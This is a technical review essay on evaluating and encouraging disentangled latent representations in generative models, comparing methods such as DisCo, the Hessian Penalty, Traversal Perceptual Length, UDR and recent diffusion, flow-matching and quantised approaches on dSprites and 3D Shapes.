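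Voynov and Babenko acknowledge that the reconstructor's accuracy doesn't directly measure interpretability. They propose a separate test with eleven people who have worked in machine learning or computer vision. Each person sees what a direction does to ten random images and judges whether the direction acts consistently and whether it affects a single, easily interpreted factor. A direction passes only if both answers are yes.

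*Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022), which applies the method to medical images, is less cautious. It argues that the directions are likely to be interpretable and to affect all images equally, because otherwise they would be hard to distinguish. This is a reasonable argument for consistency, since a direction that widened the smile in some faces and darkened the hair in others would be hard to recognise. But it doesn't establish that a direction is interpretable, because u and v are also consistent and easy to distinguish. Rotating the two directions together by any angle keeps them perpendicular and equally recognisable.

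For Voynov and Babenko, a simple change is therefore a distinctive one that looks much the same whatever the starting image.

### Comparing changes with each other

Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, also search a fixed generator, but their method, DisCo, compares changes instead of classifying them. An encoder E turns each image into 32 numbers. DisCo then describes a change by the absolute difference between the encodings of the images before and after a shift:

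v = |E(after) − E(before)|.

It scales v to length 1, so that a small shift and a large one in the same direction can have the same description. Training makes the descriptions of shifts in the same direction more similar, even if the shifts start from different images, and makes the descriptions of shifts in different directions less similar. This is called contrastive learning. Similarity here is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, if descriptions had only two numbers, (1, 0) would have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0 with (0, 1) and 0.71 with (0.71, 0.71).

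Ren and colleagues add a "domination loss", which encourages each direction to change only one number in the encoding. Large latent spaces commonly contain different directions that do the same thing, so DisCo treats changes from different directions as matching if their similarity is at least 0.95.

In one test, a classifier that estimates the direction and size of each shift replaced the contrastive approach. On 3D Shapes, MIG fell from 0.562 to 0.002 and the DCI disentanglement score from 0.736 to 0.452, probably because a classifier can identify a direction from any combination of the encoder's numbers, so nothing encourages the encoder to use a separate number for each direction. In another test, removing the domination loss lowered MIG from 0.547 to 0.134, but DCI only from 0.730 to 0.681. These tests used a single random seed, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the results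 suggest that recognising changes is not enough to produce a disentangled encoding.

DisCo defines "simple" more strictly than Voynov and Babenko do, since a change should also affect only one number in a learned description of the image. However, the encoder that produces this description and the directions adapt to each other, so in the coloured room the encoder can use one number for u and another for v. A shift along u then has the description (1, 0) and a shift along v has (0, 1), just as shifts in wall colour and floor colour would if the encoder used one number for each colour.

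Something else has to determine the choice between these solutions, and Ren and colleagues point to the pretrained generator as an inductive bias. Their results with StyleGAN2 support this. StyleGAN2 first converts its random input into an intermediate code, which earlier work had found to be more interpretable than the input. Searching the intermediate space gave a MIG of 0.547, compared with 0.242 for the original input space.

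### Penalising interactions

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) aims to make the effect of each latent dimension independent of the values of the others, without using a recogniser. For example, if a pixel's brightness is z₁ + z₂, raising z₁ by 1 always adds 1. If it is z₁ × z₂, raising z₁ by 1 adds z₂, so the two dimensions interact.

The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes such interactions. Its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of dimension i changes when dimension j changes slightly. The Hessian Penalty is the sum of the squares of all entries with i ≠ j. For z₁ + z₂ this sum is 0, and for z₁ × z₂ it is 1² + 1² = 2. A generator has many outputs, each with its own Hessian, and the penalty uses the largest sum among them.

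Calculating all these entries would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues estimate the penalty from a few extra images. They nudge every latent dimension at once by a small amount δ, choosing up or down at random for each, and write the choices as a vector v of +1s and −1s. They then calculate

[G(z + δv) − 2G(z) + G(z − δv)]/δ².

If the second derivatives are exact, the variance of this quantity over random choices of v is twice the sum of squares. For z₁ × z₂, the result is 2 when both nudges go the same way and −2 when they go opposite ways, so the variance is 4, and the sum of squares is 2. In practice, two random choices of v are usually enough for training.

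Unlike the methods based on recognition, this penalty can sometimes distinguish a blended code from the original even at its ideal solution. Suppose the redness of the wall is a² instead of a. In the rotated code, a² = (u² − 2uv + v²)/2. The uv term is an interaction, so the penalty favours the original code, a and b. If redness is simply a, the formula in u and v has no such term and the penalty is zero for both codes. The penalty can therefore distinguish the codes only when effects are curved.

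Here a change is "simple" if it doesn't depend on the other latent dimensions, which differs from what people would call simple. Peebles and colleagues note that an output of βz³ incurs no penalty, however large β is and however abruptly the image changes. One dimension can also control two concepts. In computer-rendered scenes with two objects, a single dimension changed both objects' colours, although those colours varied independently in the dataset.

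The penalty can also be high for a sensible code. If an object can move, the pixels affected by its colour depend on where it is, so separate dimensions for colour and position interact in pixel space. Peebles and colleagues apply the penalty to the generator's intermediate features, which may reduce this problem. The interactions still became weaker after fine-tuning with the penalty. On scenes with one object, the share of Hessians whose largest entry was on the diagonal rose from 69.8% to 85.7%.

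A generator can also avoid the penalty by ignoring its latent code. This can be useful because it lets the model switch off dimensions it doesn't need. When only one factor varied, training effectively switched off 11 of 12 dimensions. But fine-tuning sometimes made the whole generator collapse unless Peebles and colleagues increased the penalty gradually.

They also used the penalty to search for directions in BigGAN without changing its weights. In their example images of golden retrievers, their direction for rotation kept the dogs better aligned than the one Voynov and Babenko found. However, some of BigGAN's original latent dimensions controlled lighting, colour and background removal better than the new directions did.

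Zhu and colleagues compared their model with the Hessian Penalty on scenes with one object. Their model used one dimension for horizontal position and another for vertical position, while the Hessian Penalty model spread position over three. Their model also had a lower Perceptual Path Length than the fine-tuned Hessian Penalty model (9.2 compared with 39.7), but a worse FID (9.2 compared with 6.1). With two objects, their model separated the positions but still mixed properties such as size and shape. Because the model combined the PS loss with spatial masks, the comparison can't show how much the preference for simple changes contributed.

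## Can perceptual distance pick out the interpretable axes?

A recogniser trained together with the generator can learn to detect signals that people miss. Perceptual distance avoids this problem because it comes from a network with fixed weights, usually VGG16, that was already trained to classify photographs. The distance between two images is how far apart the network's features for them are. If this distance were reliably smaller for changes along interpretable axes than for changes along blended axes, it could provide a score without ground-truth factors. Kim and Mnih called a reliable score of this kind an important goal, because real uses of unsupervised disentanglement have no known factors to check against.

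Perceptual distance still depends on human judgement to some extent. VGG16 learned from photographs that people labelled, and some versions of the distance also weight its features to match human ratings of similarity. These labels and ratings provide information about what people notice, but not about which factors a new dataset contains.

### Perceptual Path Length

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced Perceptual Path Length (PPL) together with StyleGAN. The paper starts from a symptom of entanglement, which is that moving gradually between two latent codes can produce a feature that neither end image has, such as glasses halfway between two faces without them.

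To measure such detours, they draw two random codes, pick a random point t on the path between them, take a tiny step of ε = 0.0001 and compare the images before and after it:

PPL = E[d(G(point at t), G(point at t + ε))/ε²].

Their distance d is quadratic, so halving the step ε cuts d to a quarter. They correct for this by dividing d by ε², and they average the result over 100,000 steps.

Karras and colleagues also report a second measure, separability, which does need labels. It measures how well a flat boundary in the latent space divides faces with an attribute, such as maleness, from faces without it. The two measures don't always agree. Lower is better for both:

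| Generator | PPL | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, input code | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Style-based, intermediate code | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| Style-based with added noise inputs, intermediate code | 200.5 | 3.54 |

Switching to the style-based design made the attributes much easier to separate, but PPL rose slightly, partly because paths through the intermediate space can cross regions that the generator never uses. When Karras and colleagues measured PPL only at the ends of the paths, the style-based design scored lower than the traditional one (376.6 versus 415.3). With either measurement, though, adding noise inputs more than halved PPL and hardly changed separability, so PPL must depend on something besides how well the attributes are separated.

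PPL also doesn't change when the latent axes are rotated. In the coloured room, the codes form a round cloud, so a rotated pair of random codes is just as likely as the original pair, and the path between them rotates with them. The generator with the blended latents u and v therefore has exactly the same PPL as the one with wall colour and floor colour.

Peebles and colleagues nevertheless report PPL as a disentanglement measure, because most alternatives require an encoder, which a GAN lacks. They also describe it as a measure of smoothness, which is more accurate. The low PPL that Zhu and colleagues report, compared with the Hessian Penalty, on scenes with one object is therefore evidence that the changes are smooth, but only weak evidence about whether each change has its own axis.

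### Rotating a disentangled code

Zhu and colleagues instead measure distances along the latent axes themselves. They take a model of 3D Shapes in which one dimension, c₁, controls the wall colour and another, c₂, controls the floor colour. They then rotate the axes by an angle α, which leaves the two dimensions independent but blends the colours. To see whether perceptual distance registers the difference, they lay an N × N grid over the plane, with both coordinates running from −4 to 4, and add up the distances between neighbouring images along the rotated c₁ axis:

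total(α) = sum over the grid of d(G(R(α)(c₁, c₂)), G(R(α)(c₁ + 8/N, c₂))),

where R(α) is the rotation.

The total has local minima at −90, 0, 90 and 180 degrees, exactly where the axis controls a single colour. Zhu and colleagues call the code "perceptually anisotropic" because it differs perceptually between directions even though it is statistically the same in all of them. They repeated the test with other pairs of factors from 3D Shapes and with pairs of facial attributes from CelebA, such as smile and hair colour, and most pairs behaved the same way.

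This is the paper's most direct evidence that a computer can distinguish interpretable axes from blended ones without image labels. But the test starts with axes that already match the concepts and rotates them only two at a time. A search that started from a thoroughly entangled 25-dimensional code might end up in a different local minimum.

### Why would rotation lengthen the path?

A toy calculation illustrates what the result depends on, though VGG16 features are far more complicated. Suppose that changing either the wall colour or the floor colour by one unit produces a perceptual distance of 1. A one-unit step along an axis rotated by α changes one colour by cos α and the other by sin α. If the two distances add, the step produces a perceptual distance of |cos α| + |sin α|. If they combine as in Euclidean distance, it produces √(cos² α + sin² α), which is always 1.

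| Rotation | Distances add | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 1.37 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |

The other rotated axis gives the same values, so the total over both axes grows by the same proportion. When distances add, the interpretable axes give the shortest paths, for the same reason that the L₁ penalty of Rhodes and Lee favours them. With Euclidean distance and two equally strong factors, rotation doesn't change the total, so the method can't pick out the interpretable axes.

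Factors of unequal strength complicate this. If the wall colour has a strength of 10 and the floor colour a strength of 1, and distances add, the length along the first axis is 10 at 0 degrees, peaks at 10.05 at about 6 degrees and then falls to 1 at 90 degrees. The local minimum at 0 degrees is too shallow to see in a plot. With Euclidean distance, there is no minimum at 0 degrees. Adding up both axes helps, because the Euclidean total is 11 when the axes are aligned and 14.2 at 45 degrees. But if the distance is quadratic, as in PPL, the total over both axes is the same at every angle, whatever the strengths.

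Zhu and colleagues say only that they compute the distance with VGG16, so it isn't clear which of these cases applies. The minima at both 0 and 90 degrees look most like the additive case. This may be because the colours change in jumps. 3D Shapes has only ten wall colours and ten floor colours, and a generator may switch between them fairly abruptly. A path at 45 degrees then crosses 0.71 times as many wall jumps as a path along the wall axis, and 0.71 times as many floor jumps as a path along the floor axis. Two jumps seldom fall in the same small step, so each counts in full, and the total is 1.41 times as large under any of the three formulas. If this explanation is right, the effect could be weaker for factors that vary smoothly.

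### From a test to a score

Traversal Perceptual Length (TPL) turns the idea into a score for a whole model. For each dimension i, Zhu and colleagues draw codes at random, move cᵢ from −4 to 4 in N small steps while the other dimensions stay fixed, and add up the perceptual distances between successive images. The average over codes is tplᵢ. The score for the model is

TPL = sum of tplᵢ over all dimensions with tplᵢ ≥ S.

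The threshold S removes dimensions that hardly change the image. For example, if three dimensions have lengths of 6, 4 and 0.005 and S is 0.01, the model has two active dimensions and a TPL of 10. Zhu and colleagues use 0.01 on dSprites, 0.3 on CelebA and 0.5 on FFHQ, with about 50 steps per dimension.

The traversal range from −4 to 4 gives a lot of weight to unusual images. Half of each traversal lies outside −2 to 2, but only about 5% of values drawn from a standard normal distribution do. A model that behaves well on typical codes and badly on extreme ones could therefore get a poor TPL.

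Zhu and colleagues tested the score on 1,800 VAEs trained on dSprites, which Locatello and colleagues had released from their large experiment. The models range from good to very bad. Zhu and colleagues compared the TPL ranking with four scores that use the true factors: the three introduced earlier and the BetaVAE score, the older measure that Kim and Mnih wanted to replace. A positive rank correlation in the table means that models with a lower TPL tended to do better on the other score.

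| Measure | DCI | MIG | FactorVAE score | BetaVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPL, all models | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| TPL, more than four active dimensions | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE score, all models | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

TPL uses no labels, but among models with more than four active dimensions it agreed with DCI and MIG almost as well as the FactorVAE score did. It agreed less well with the BetaVAE score, but that score can be perfect even when a model has missed a factor. Kim and Mnih explain that the score's classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination.

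Without the restriction on active dimensions, the results are much weaker. About 250 models have some of the best TPL scores but generally do poorly on the supervised metrics. According to Zhu and colleagues, these models encode only three of the five factors in dSprites. Such a model can separate its three factors perfectly, and its TPL score is better because there are fewer lengths to add up.

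Zhu and colleagues argue that one can remove these models without labels, since TPL itself counts the active dimensions. They are right about the count, but the cut-off is harder to choose without labels. Requiring more than four active dimensions works well on dSprites, which has five factors, but nobody would know the number of factors in a new dataset. They also suggest removing models with a poor FID. This could help with photographs, where a model that ignores some factors also produces less varied images, but they don't report how well it would have worked on the 1,800 models.

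### Where TPL goes wrong

TPL is biased towards blurry generators because a blurry image has less detail to change. TPL and image quality therefore have to be read together.

The rotation test also has exceptions. The minima don't line up with the axes for shape and size in 3D Shapes, or for some facial attributes paired with turning the head sideways. Zhu and colleagues suggest two causes. Sometimes the model hadn't fully separated the two factors, so its axes were wrong. In other cases one factor changed the image so much that it dominated the total, as in the toy example with strengths of 10 and 1. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. If a missing minimum can always be attributed to the model, only a dataset with known factors and a perfect generator could settle the question.

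The perceptual distance can understate changes that people notice immediately. One dimension of the FFHQ model controls colour saturation, for example, but has a very low tplᵢ. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to VGG16, whose features respond more to the content of an image than to such changes. Ignoring saturation helps a network recognise a dog in any light. A factor that people see clearly might therefore fall below the threshold S and count as inactive.

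In general, though, they found that the ordering of dimensions by tplᵢ matched common sense about which changes in a face are significant. This helps someone looking through the 30 dimensions of the FFHQ model. But significance is different from interpretability, because a large change can be a confusing mixture and a small one can be clear.

### Comparing TPL with agreement between models

Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), developed by Duan and colleagues, is the natural alternative. It scores a model by its similarity to other runs. To compare two models, UDR calculates how strongly each dimension of one is associated with each dimension of the other. For every informative dimension in either model, it divides the square of the dimension's strongest association by the sum of all its associations. The pair's score is the average of these values, and a model's score is the median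 over its pairs.

In the coloured room, two models that both separate wall colour from floor colour have associations of 1 between matching dimensions and 0 between the others, so their score is 1. If one model's axes are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, all the associations are about 0.71. Each dimension contributes 0.5/1.41, so the score falls to 0.35.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on one type of model, TC-VAE, which penalises dependence among the dimensions much as FactorVAE does. The rank correlations, without any restriction on active dimensions, were:

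| Measure | DCI | MIG | FactorVAE score | BetaVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| TPL | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

TPL looks much better than UDR on DCI and MIG, but most of its advantage on MIG disappears against the best version of UDR. Duan and colleagues tested four versions, and 0.37 is the lowest of their correlations with MIG for TC-VAEs on dSprites. The highest, 0.67, came from comparing models across all settings rather than only within one. That version used 60 of the 300 TC-VAEs, so the comparison with TPL is not exact. TC-VAE on dSprites was also UDR's weakest case. On 3D Shapes, the four versions reached 0.75 to 0.81, and Zhu and colleagues report no such test of TPL there.

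TPL requires fewer training runs than UDR because it can score a single model, while UDR needs several runs with each setting. Still, five comparisons per model were enough for UDR to give a reasonable ranking. In one test, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

Duan and colleagues also question whether agreement with supervised scores is the right standard. Those scores assume one correct set of factors, so they penalise a model that uses HSV if the labels use RGB. In Duan and colleagues' example, a TC-VAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751), but the β-VAE had a higher UDR score (0.607 against 0.444) and its latent traversals looked clearly better disentangled. TPL could be defended in the same way, but this defence relies on people judging the traversals by eye, which the scores were supposed to replace.

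Both methods have trouble with models that drop factors, and the problem can become serious when UDR guides the training. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) repeatedly copied and varied the models with the best UDR scores. The models learned the few factors that change the most pixels and then stopped learning new ones. One model had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of only 0.198.

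Estermann and colleagues based a method on this failure. After each round of training, they keep only images in which the factors learned so far hardly vary, so that the next round has to find others. They then use all the learned codes as substitute labels to train a final model. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, this model scored close to one trained with the true labels. Repeatedly selecting for TPL might cause a similar collapse, and a similar remedy might work.

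### Can a classifier learn the changes quickly?

The variation predictability (VP) metric, from the earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues, measures how quickly a new classifier learns to recognise what each dimension does. They generate 10,000 pairs of images that differ in one latent dimension and subtract one image in each pair from the other. For dSprites and 3D Shapes, they train a classifier to identify which dimension changed, using only 1% of the differences, and test it on the rest. The score is the classifier's average test accuracy over three repetitions.

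They calculated the VP metric for β-VAEs and CascadeVAEs with many settings and seeds. Its correlation with the FactorVAE score was 0.818 on 3D Shapes but only 0.555 on dSprites. The difference came mainly from β-VAEs with a high β, which encoded only position and scale, not shape or orientation. Changes in position and scale are easy to tell apart, so these models had a high VP metric. Without them, the correlation on dSprites was 0.785. In *DAVA*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) suspect that the metric generally favours models with fewer active dimensions, because a classifier will probably be more accurate when it has fewer to choose from.

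The VP metric is less trustworthy for models trained to make their changes predictable. It tests predictability, so these models should do well on it whether or not people find the changes any clearer. When Zhu and colleagues added their predictability loss to CascadeVAE, its VP score on dSprites rose from 59.2 to 65.5, while its FactorVAE score rose only from 91.3 to 91.7. The standard deviations were 5 to 7 points, so neither change is certain.

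### Other measures without labels

Researchers have tried several other signals. *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models through Manifold Topology* (2020) uses the topology of the sets of images a model generates. Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, rank models by how they behave during training and report that the ranking correlates with supervised scores.

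Estermann and Wattenhofer test whether a VAE's dimensions can be recombined freely. Combining, say, the pose of one face with the hair of another should produce an ordinary face if the code is disentangled, and may produce a distorted one if it isn't. They generate one set of images from codes in which the dimensions are combined as they are for real data, and another from codes in which each dimension varies independently. They then train a new network to tell the two sets apart. The score is 2 × (1 − accuracy), which is 1 if the network does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right.

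This score, called PIPE, correlated positively with DCI, MIG and the FactorVAE score on all three datasets tested. UDR's correlations changed sign on one of them, a set of rendered robotic-arm images. Estermann and Wattenhofer describe PIPE as a necessary but not sufficient condition for disentanglement. The blended code of the coloured room passes this test, just as it satisfies the mixing rule of Jung and colleagues. PIPE can therefore detect dependent dimensions but not a rotation of independent ones.

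Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, propose a measure called Distortion for choosing among the layers of a StyleGAN. The network transforms its random input in eight layers before it begins to draw, and the output of any of them can serve as a latent code. If a layer is well disentangled, the same directions should matter everywhere in it. To check this, Choi and colleagues:

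1. Estimate which directions account for most of the variation around a given code, and discard the rest as noise.
2. Measure the angles between these sets of directions for randomly chosen pairs of codes.
3. Divide the average by the same quantity for pairs of codes that are close together.

A low ratio means the important directions are much the same throughout the layer. The seventh and eighth layers had the lowest Distortion, which fits the common view that the eighth layer is the best place to look for interpretable directions. Choi and colleagues also calculated DCI with 40 classifiers for facial attributes. Layers with low Distortion had clearly higher DCI scores in two of the face models, but the relation was only moderate in the third, the standard version of StyleGAN2.

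They say the result is weaker because Distortion compares whole sets of directions, while DCI depends on the particular axes within each set. In the coloured room, u and v span the same plane as wall colour and floor colour, so Distortion is the same for both pairs. Distortion can help identify which layer to search, but choosing axes within that layer requires a measure that changes when the axes rotate, such as TPL.

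## Do the biases recover the known factors of dSprites and 3D Shapes?

Researchers know the true factors of dSprites and 3D Shapes, so they can check directly whether a model has found them. Zhu and colleagues did this with the FactorVAE score, using ten random seeds and comparing only models with continuous latent codes. The numbers in brackets show how much the runs varied and are presumably standard deviations. A dash means that Zhu and colleagues list no score.

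| Model | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 63 (6) | – |
| β-VAE | 74.41 (7.68) | 91, quoted from Kim and Mnih |
| CascadeVAE | 81.74 (2.97) | – |
| FactorVAE | 82.15 (0.88) | 89, quoted from Kim and Mnih |
| InfoGAN | 65.41 (7.03) | 83.65 (9.49) |
| IB-GAN | 80 (7) | – |
| InfoGAN-CR | 88 (1) | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 83.54 (6.91) | 92.04 (6.49) |
| Zhu and colleagues, best 10 of 30 runs by TPL | 84.22 (4.21) | 93.41 (3.34) |

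IB-GAN is a version of InfoGAN that also limits the information in the code. InfoGAN-CR adds a network that takes two generated images and predicts which latent dimension they share.

A model that captures four of the five dSprites factors perfectly and ignores the fifth scores roughly 80%, because it fails only on the batches that fix the missing factor. On 3D Shapes, which has six factors, a model that captures all but one scores roughly 83%. An average of 83.54 on dSprites is therefore compatible with a typical run missing a whole factor.

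### 3D Shapes

The combined model, with both spatial masks and the PS loss, scored 8.4 points higher than InfoGAN on 3D Shapes. The standard error of this difference is about 3.6, so the improvement is probably real. The VAEs' scores are much closer to the combined model's. Its average is only one point above the β-VAE score and has a standard error of about 2. The β-VAE score comes from another paper and has no reported spread. An ordinary β-VAE, with neither bias, may do just as well.

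Zhu and colleagues also don't report 3D Shapes scores with only the masks or only the PS loss, so the results don't show which bias helped. Locality can help separate the floor, wall and object, but when a run scores well, something else must be separating the object's colour, shape and scale.

Choosing runs by TPL raised the average score by 1.4 points on 3D Shapes and 0.7 on dSprites. If scores follow a bell curve, picking the ten best of 30 runs would raise the average by about 1.1 standard deviations, or 7 points on either dataset. TPL achieved only a small part of that gain, but it cut the spread between the selected runs by about half on 3D Shapes and by 40% on dSprites. TPL may be better at avoiding bad runs than at finding the best ones, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

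### dSprites

Zhu and colleagues left out the masks for dSprites because they consider the locality assumption false there. A sprite can appear almost anywhere and the masks can't move with it, so a mask for its shape or size has to cover nearly the whole frame.

This is a good reason to expect no benefit from the masks, but the experiment doesn't show that they do harm. With them, the model scored 81.47 (5.39), about 2 points less than without them. If the numbers in brackets are standard deviations over ten runs, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so chance could easily explain it. A small effect would also make sense, since a mask that covers almost everything imposes little restriction.

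The dSprites model doesn't use the masks, so it mainly tests the PS loss. It beat InfoGAN by 18 points, nearly six standard errors, which is the strongest evidence on known factors that the loss helps. But some of the gain may come from the generator, which feeds each of its nine latent dimensions into a different layer. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether their InfoGAN did the same. In their 2020 paper, feeding the code into several layers improved the variation predictability metric on faces.

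InfoGAN-CR did best on dSprites. Zhu and colleagues object that it had exactly as many latent dimensions as there are true factors, a number that a researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know. The objection is fair, but InfoGAN-CR also relies on a bias much like theirs, since its extra network rewards changes that are easy to tell apart.

### Adding predictability to a VAE

In their 2020 paper, Zhu and colleagues added their variation predictability loss to CascadeVAE, which lets information into its latent dimensions gradually. The FactorVAE score rose by only 0.4 points on dSprites. On 3D Shapes it rose from 94.7 (2.1) to 95.6 (2.4), a gain of 0.9 with a standard error of about 1. They suggest that independence matters most on these datasets, which would leave little for another bias to add. This is plausible because both datasets contain every combination of factor values exactly once.

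The same experiment shows that comparing scores between papers is risky. CascadeVAE scored 91.3 on dSprites in 2020 but 81.74 in the 2021 comparison, which allowed only continuous codes. That restriction probably explains most of the difference, because CascadeVAE can also use a discrete code, which suits a factor like shape with three separate values. By the 2020 scores, CascadeVAE without any preference for local or simple changes would beat the combined model on both datasets.

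### Scenes with one or two objects

Zhu and colleagues also used two small variants of CLEVR, the dataset of rendered solids, with 10,000 images each. In Clevr-Simple, one object varies in colour, shape and position. Clevr-Complex has two objects that also vary in size, for a total of ten factors.

On Clevr-Complex, the model separated the objects' positions but not their size and shape. Neither bias helps much with size and shape, because both properties alter the object's outline in the same place, and a network may recognise a change that makes a cube larger and rounder as easily as a change in size alone. Zhu and colleagues describe scenes with several objects as an unsolved problem.

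The model had ten latent dimensions, which happens to match the ten factors of Clevr-Complex. It still mixed the factors, despite having the same advantage that the paper criticises in InfoGAN-CR.

The success with position is also hard to attribute to locality. The objects in these scenes move, as the sprites do, yet Zhu and colleagues kept the masks here. Even a mask that followed the object perfectly would not favor horizontal and vertical movement over two diagonal movements.

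They didn't report a FactorVAE score for either variant. On Clevr-Complex, their Perceptual Path Length was 17.4, against 83.9 for InfoGAN and 73.1 for the Hessian Penalty trained from scratch. The low value indicates smooth changes, but rotating the axes wouldn't change it, so the evidence that the positions are separate comes from latent traversals. Image quality was worse than InfoGAN's, with an FID of 10.8 against 4.2, which they think may be due to the small number of images.

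### From pretrained GANs to diffusion models

Much of the later work looks for factors in a generator that already produces good images, without changing it. Ren and colleagues' DisCo, which contrasts changes with each other, had a DCI score of 0.708 on 3D Shapes with a pretrained GAN, averaged over 25 runs. Voynov and Babenko's search, which classifies changes instead, scored 0.380 with the same kind of GAN, and FactorVAE scored 0.611. Making changes distinct in a learned description of the image was therefore enough to beat FactorVAE, while making them recognisable was not.

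DisCo also worked with a pretrained VAE. Using the VAE raised DCI to 0.844 but lowered MIG from 0.512 to 0.331, so the better generator depends on the measure.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, applied a similar idea to a pretrained diffusion model. An encoder describes an image with ten short vectors. For each vector, a second network learns a correction to the diffusion model's noise removal that steers the result towards images with the corresponding property. Training then checks the corrections:

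1. Choose one of the ten vectors and apply only its correction.
2. Encode the resulting image.
3. Adjust the second network, but not the encoder, so that the chosen vector moves closer to that of the original image, while the other nine stay the same as they would be without the correction.

The reward is a classification loss for identifying the chosen vector from the size of these differences, which closely resembles the guessing game in VPGAN. Removing the whole check lowered the FactorVAE score on 3D Shapes from 90.2% to 65.3% and DCI from 0.723 to 0.414, so the pretrained model alone did not separate the factors well.

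Jung and colleagues used DisDiff's encoder and diffusion decoder but replaced this check with their rule for mixing images. Their model found all six factors of 3D Shapes, with a DCI score of 0.887. Because the networks are the same, the difference in results is reasonable evidence that the mixing rule helps, at least when the user picks the right one.

### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into an image gradually, by predicting the direction and speed of the change at each moment. The initial noise normally has no meaningful structure. Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, replace part of it with a latent code that an encoder extracts from the image. The code follows a mixture of ten bell curves, which the model learns, and one version also penalises dependence among the dimensions, as β-TCVAE does. (β-TCVAE is the VAE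 that earlier comparisons called TC-VAE.)

They compared the scores of their model, SCFM, with those collected in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), which uses a flow with a separate condition for each factor. The DisCo row below comes from Yang and colleagues, whose β-TCVAE and DisDiff results are identical to those in the newer comparison. All scores are for 3D Shapes.

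| Model | Main bias | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | Independent dimensions | 87.3% (7.4) | 0.613 (0.114) |
| DisCo | Distinct changes in a pretrained GAN | 87.7% (3.1) | 0.708 (0.048) |
| DisDiff | Distinct changes in a pretrained diffusion model | 90.2% (4.3) | 0.723 (0.013) |
| FDAE | Masks paired with content codes | 99.8% (0.3) | 0.762 (0.064) |
| SCFM | Independent dimensions and a clustered code | 95.7% (8.3) | 0.828 (0.054) |
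| EncDiff | Cross-attention | 99.9% (0.1) | 0.952 (0.028) |

EncDiff, the best of these, gives several codes to a diffusion model through cross-attention. The model calculates how much to use each code at each position in the feature map, so a code can influence some places more than others, and the affected region can change from image to image. This is a looser form of locality than a rectangular mask, and nothing forces a code to stay local. Cross-attention doesn't help in every design. When Yang and colleagues tried it in DisDiff, DCI fell from 0.723 to 0.591, perhaps because each condition there consisted of a single code, with no other codes to weight it against.

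Wu and Zheng reported a DCI score of 0.917 for FDAE, their model with movable masks, much higher than the 0.762 in the later comparison. The difference may come from how each team trained the model or shortened its long codes before scoring. Because scores for the same model can vary this much, small differences between rows in the table mean little.

### Codes made of discrete parts

Another group of recent methods limits the values that a code can take. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, build the code from pairs of long vectors. Each pair has a fixed random vector sᵢ, which works like a label for a slot such as "wall colour", and a value vector vᵢ, such as "red". The code is

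z = s₁ ⊗ v₁ + s₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + s_m ⊗ v_m,

where ⊗ is circular convolution, an operation that mixes two vectors into a third of the same length. Applying an approximate inverse of s₁ to z recovers v₁ plus some noise from the other pairs. A small network reduces the noise, and the model then replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned list of allowed values. This last step is called quantisation.

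Velasquez Olivera and colleagues gave every model the same encoder and decoder and one and a half times as many slots or dimensions as there are factors, which makes nine for 3D Shapes. These are the DCI disentanglement scores on that dataset, averaged over five seeds:

| Model | Quantisation | Slots with fixed labels | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | No | No | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | No | No | 0.45 |
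| VQ-VAE | Yes | No | 0.71 |
| QLAE | Yes | No | 0.76 |
| Holographic model | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |

Most of the improvement over the β-VAE appears with quantisation, and the slots add a further 0.12 over the best quantised competitor. Quantisation suits 3D Shapes, where every factor has between 4 and 15 possible values.

To explain the result, Velasquez Olivera and colleagues prove that the recovered slots are nearly independent when the vectors are long. They also prove a limit on how much information the code can hold, which discourages storing a factor twice. Neither result rules out the last-digit scrambling of wall and floor colours, because the scrambled numbers are also independent, need no more entries in the list and repeat no information. The unscrambled version may be easier for the decoder to learn.

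*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, a 2025 paper, uses discreteness differently. Its method, Cliff, looks for sudden jumps in the density of the codes and aligns the latent axes with them. For example, if wall and floor colour are independent and uniform, the codes fill a square with edges parallel to the axes, and a 45-degree rotation would tilt those edges away from the axes. Cliff had a DCI score of 0.803 (0.026) on 3D Shapes and beat the β-VAE baseline, even though the jumps in this dataset are not pronounced.

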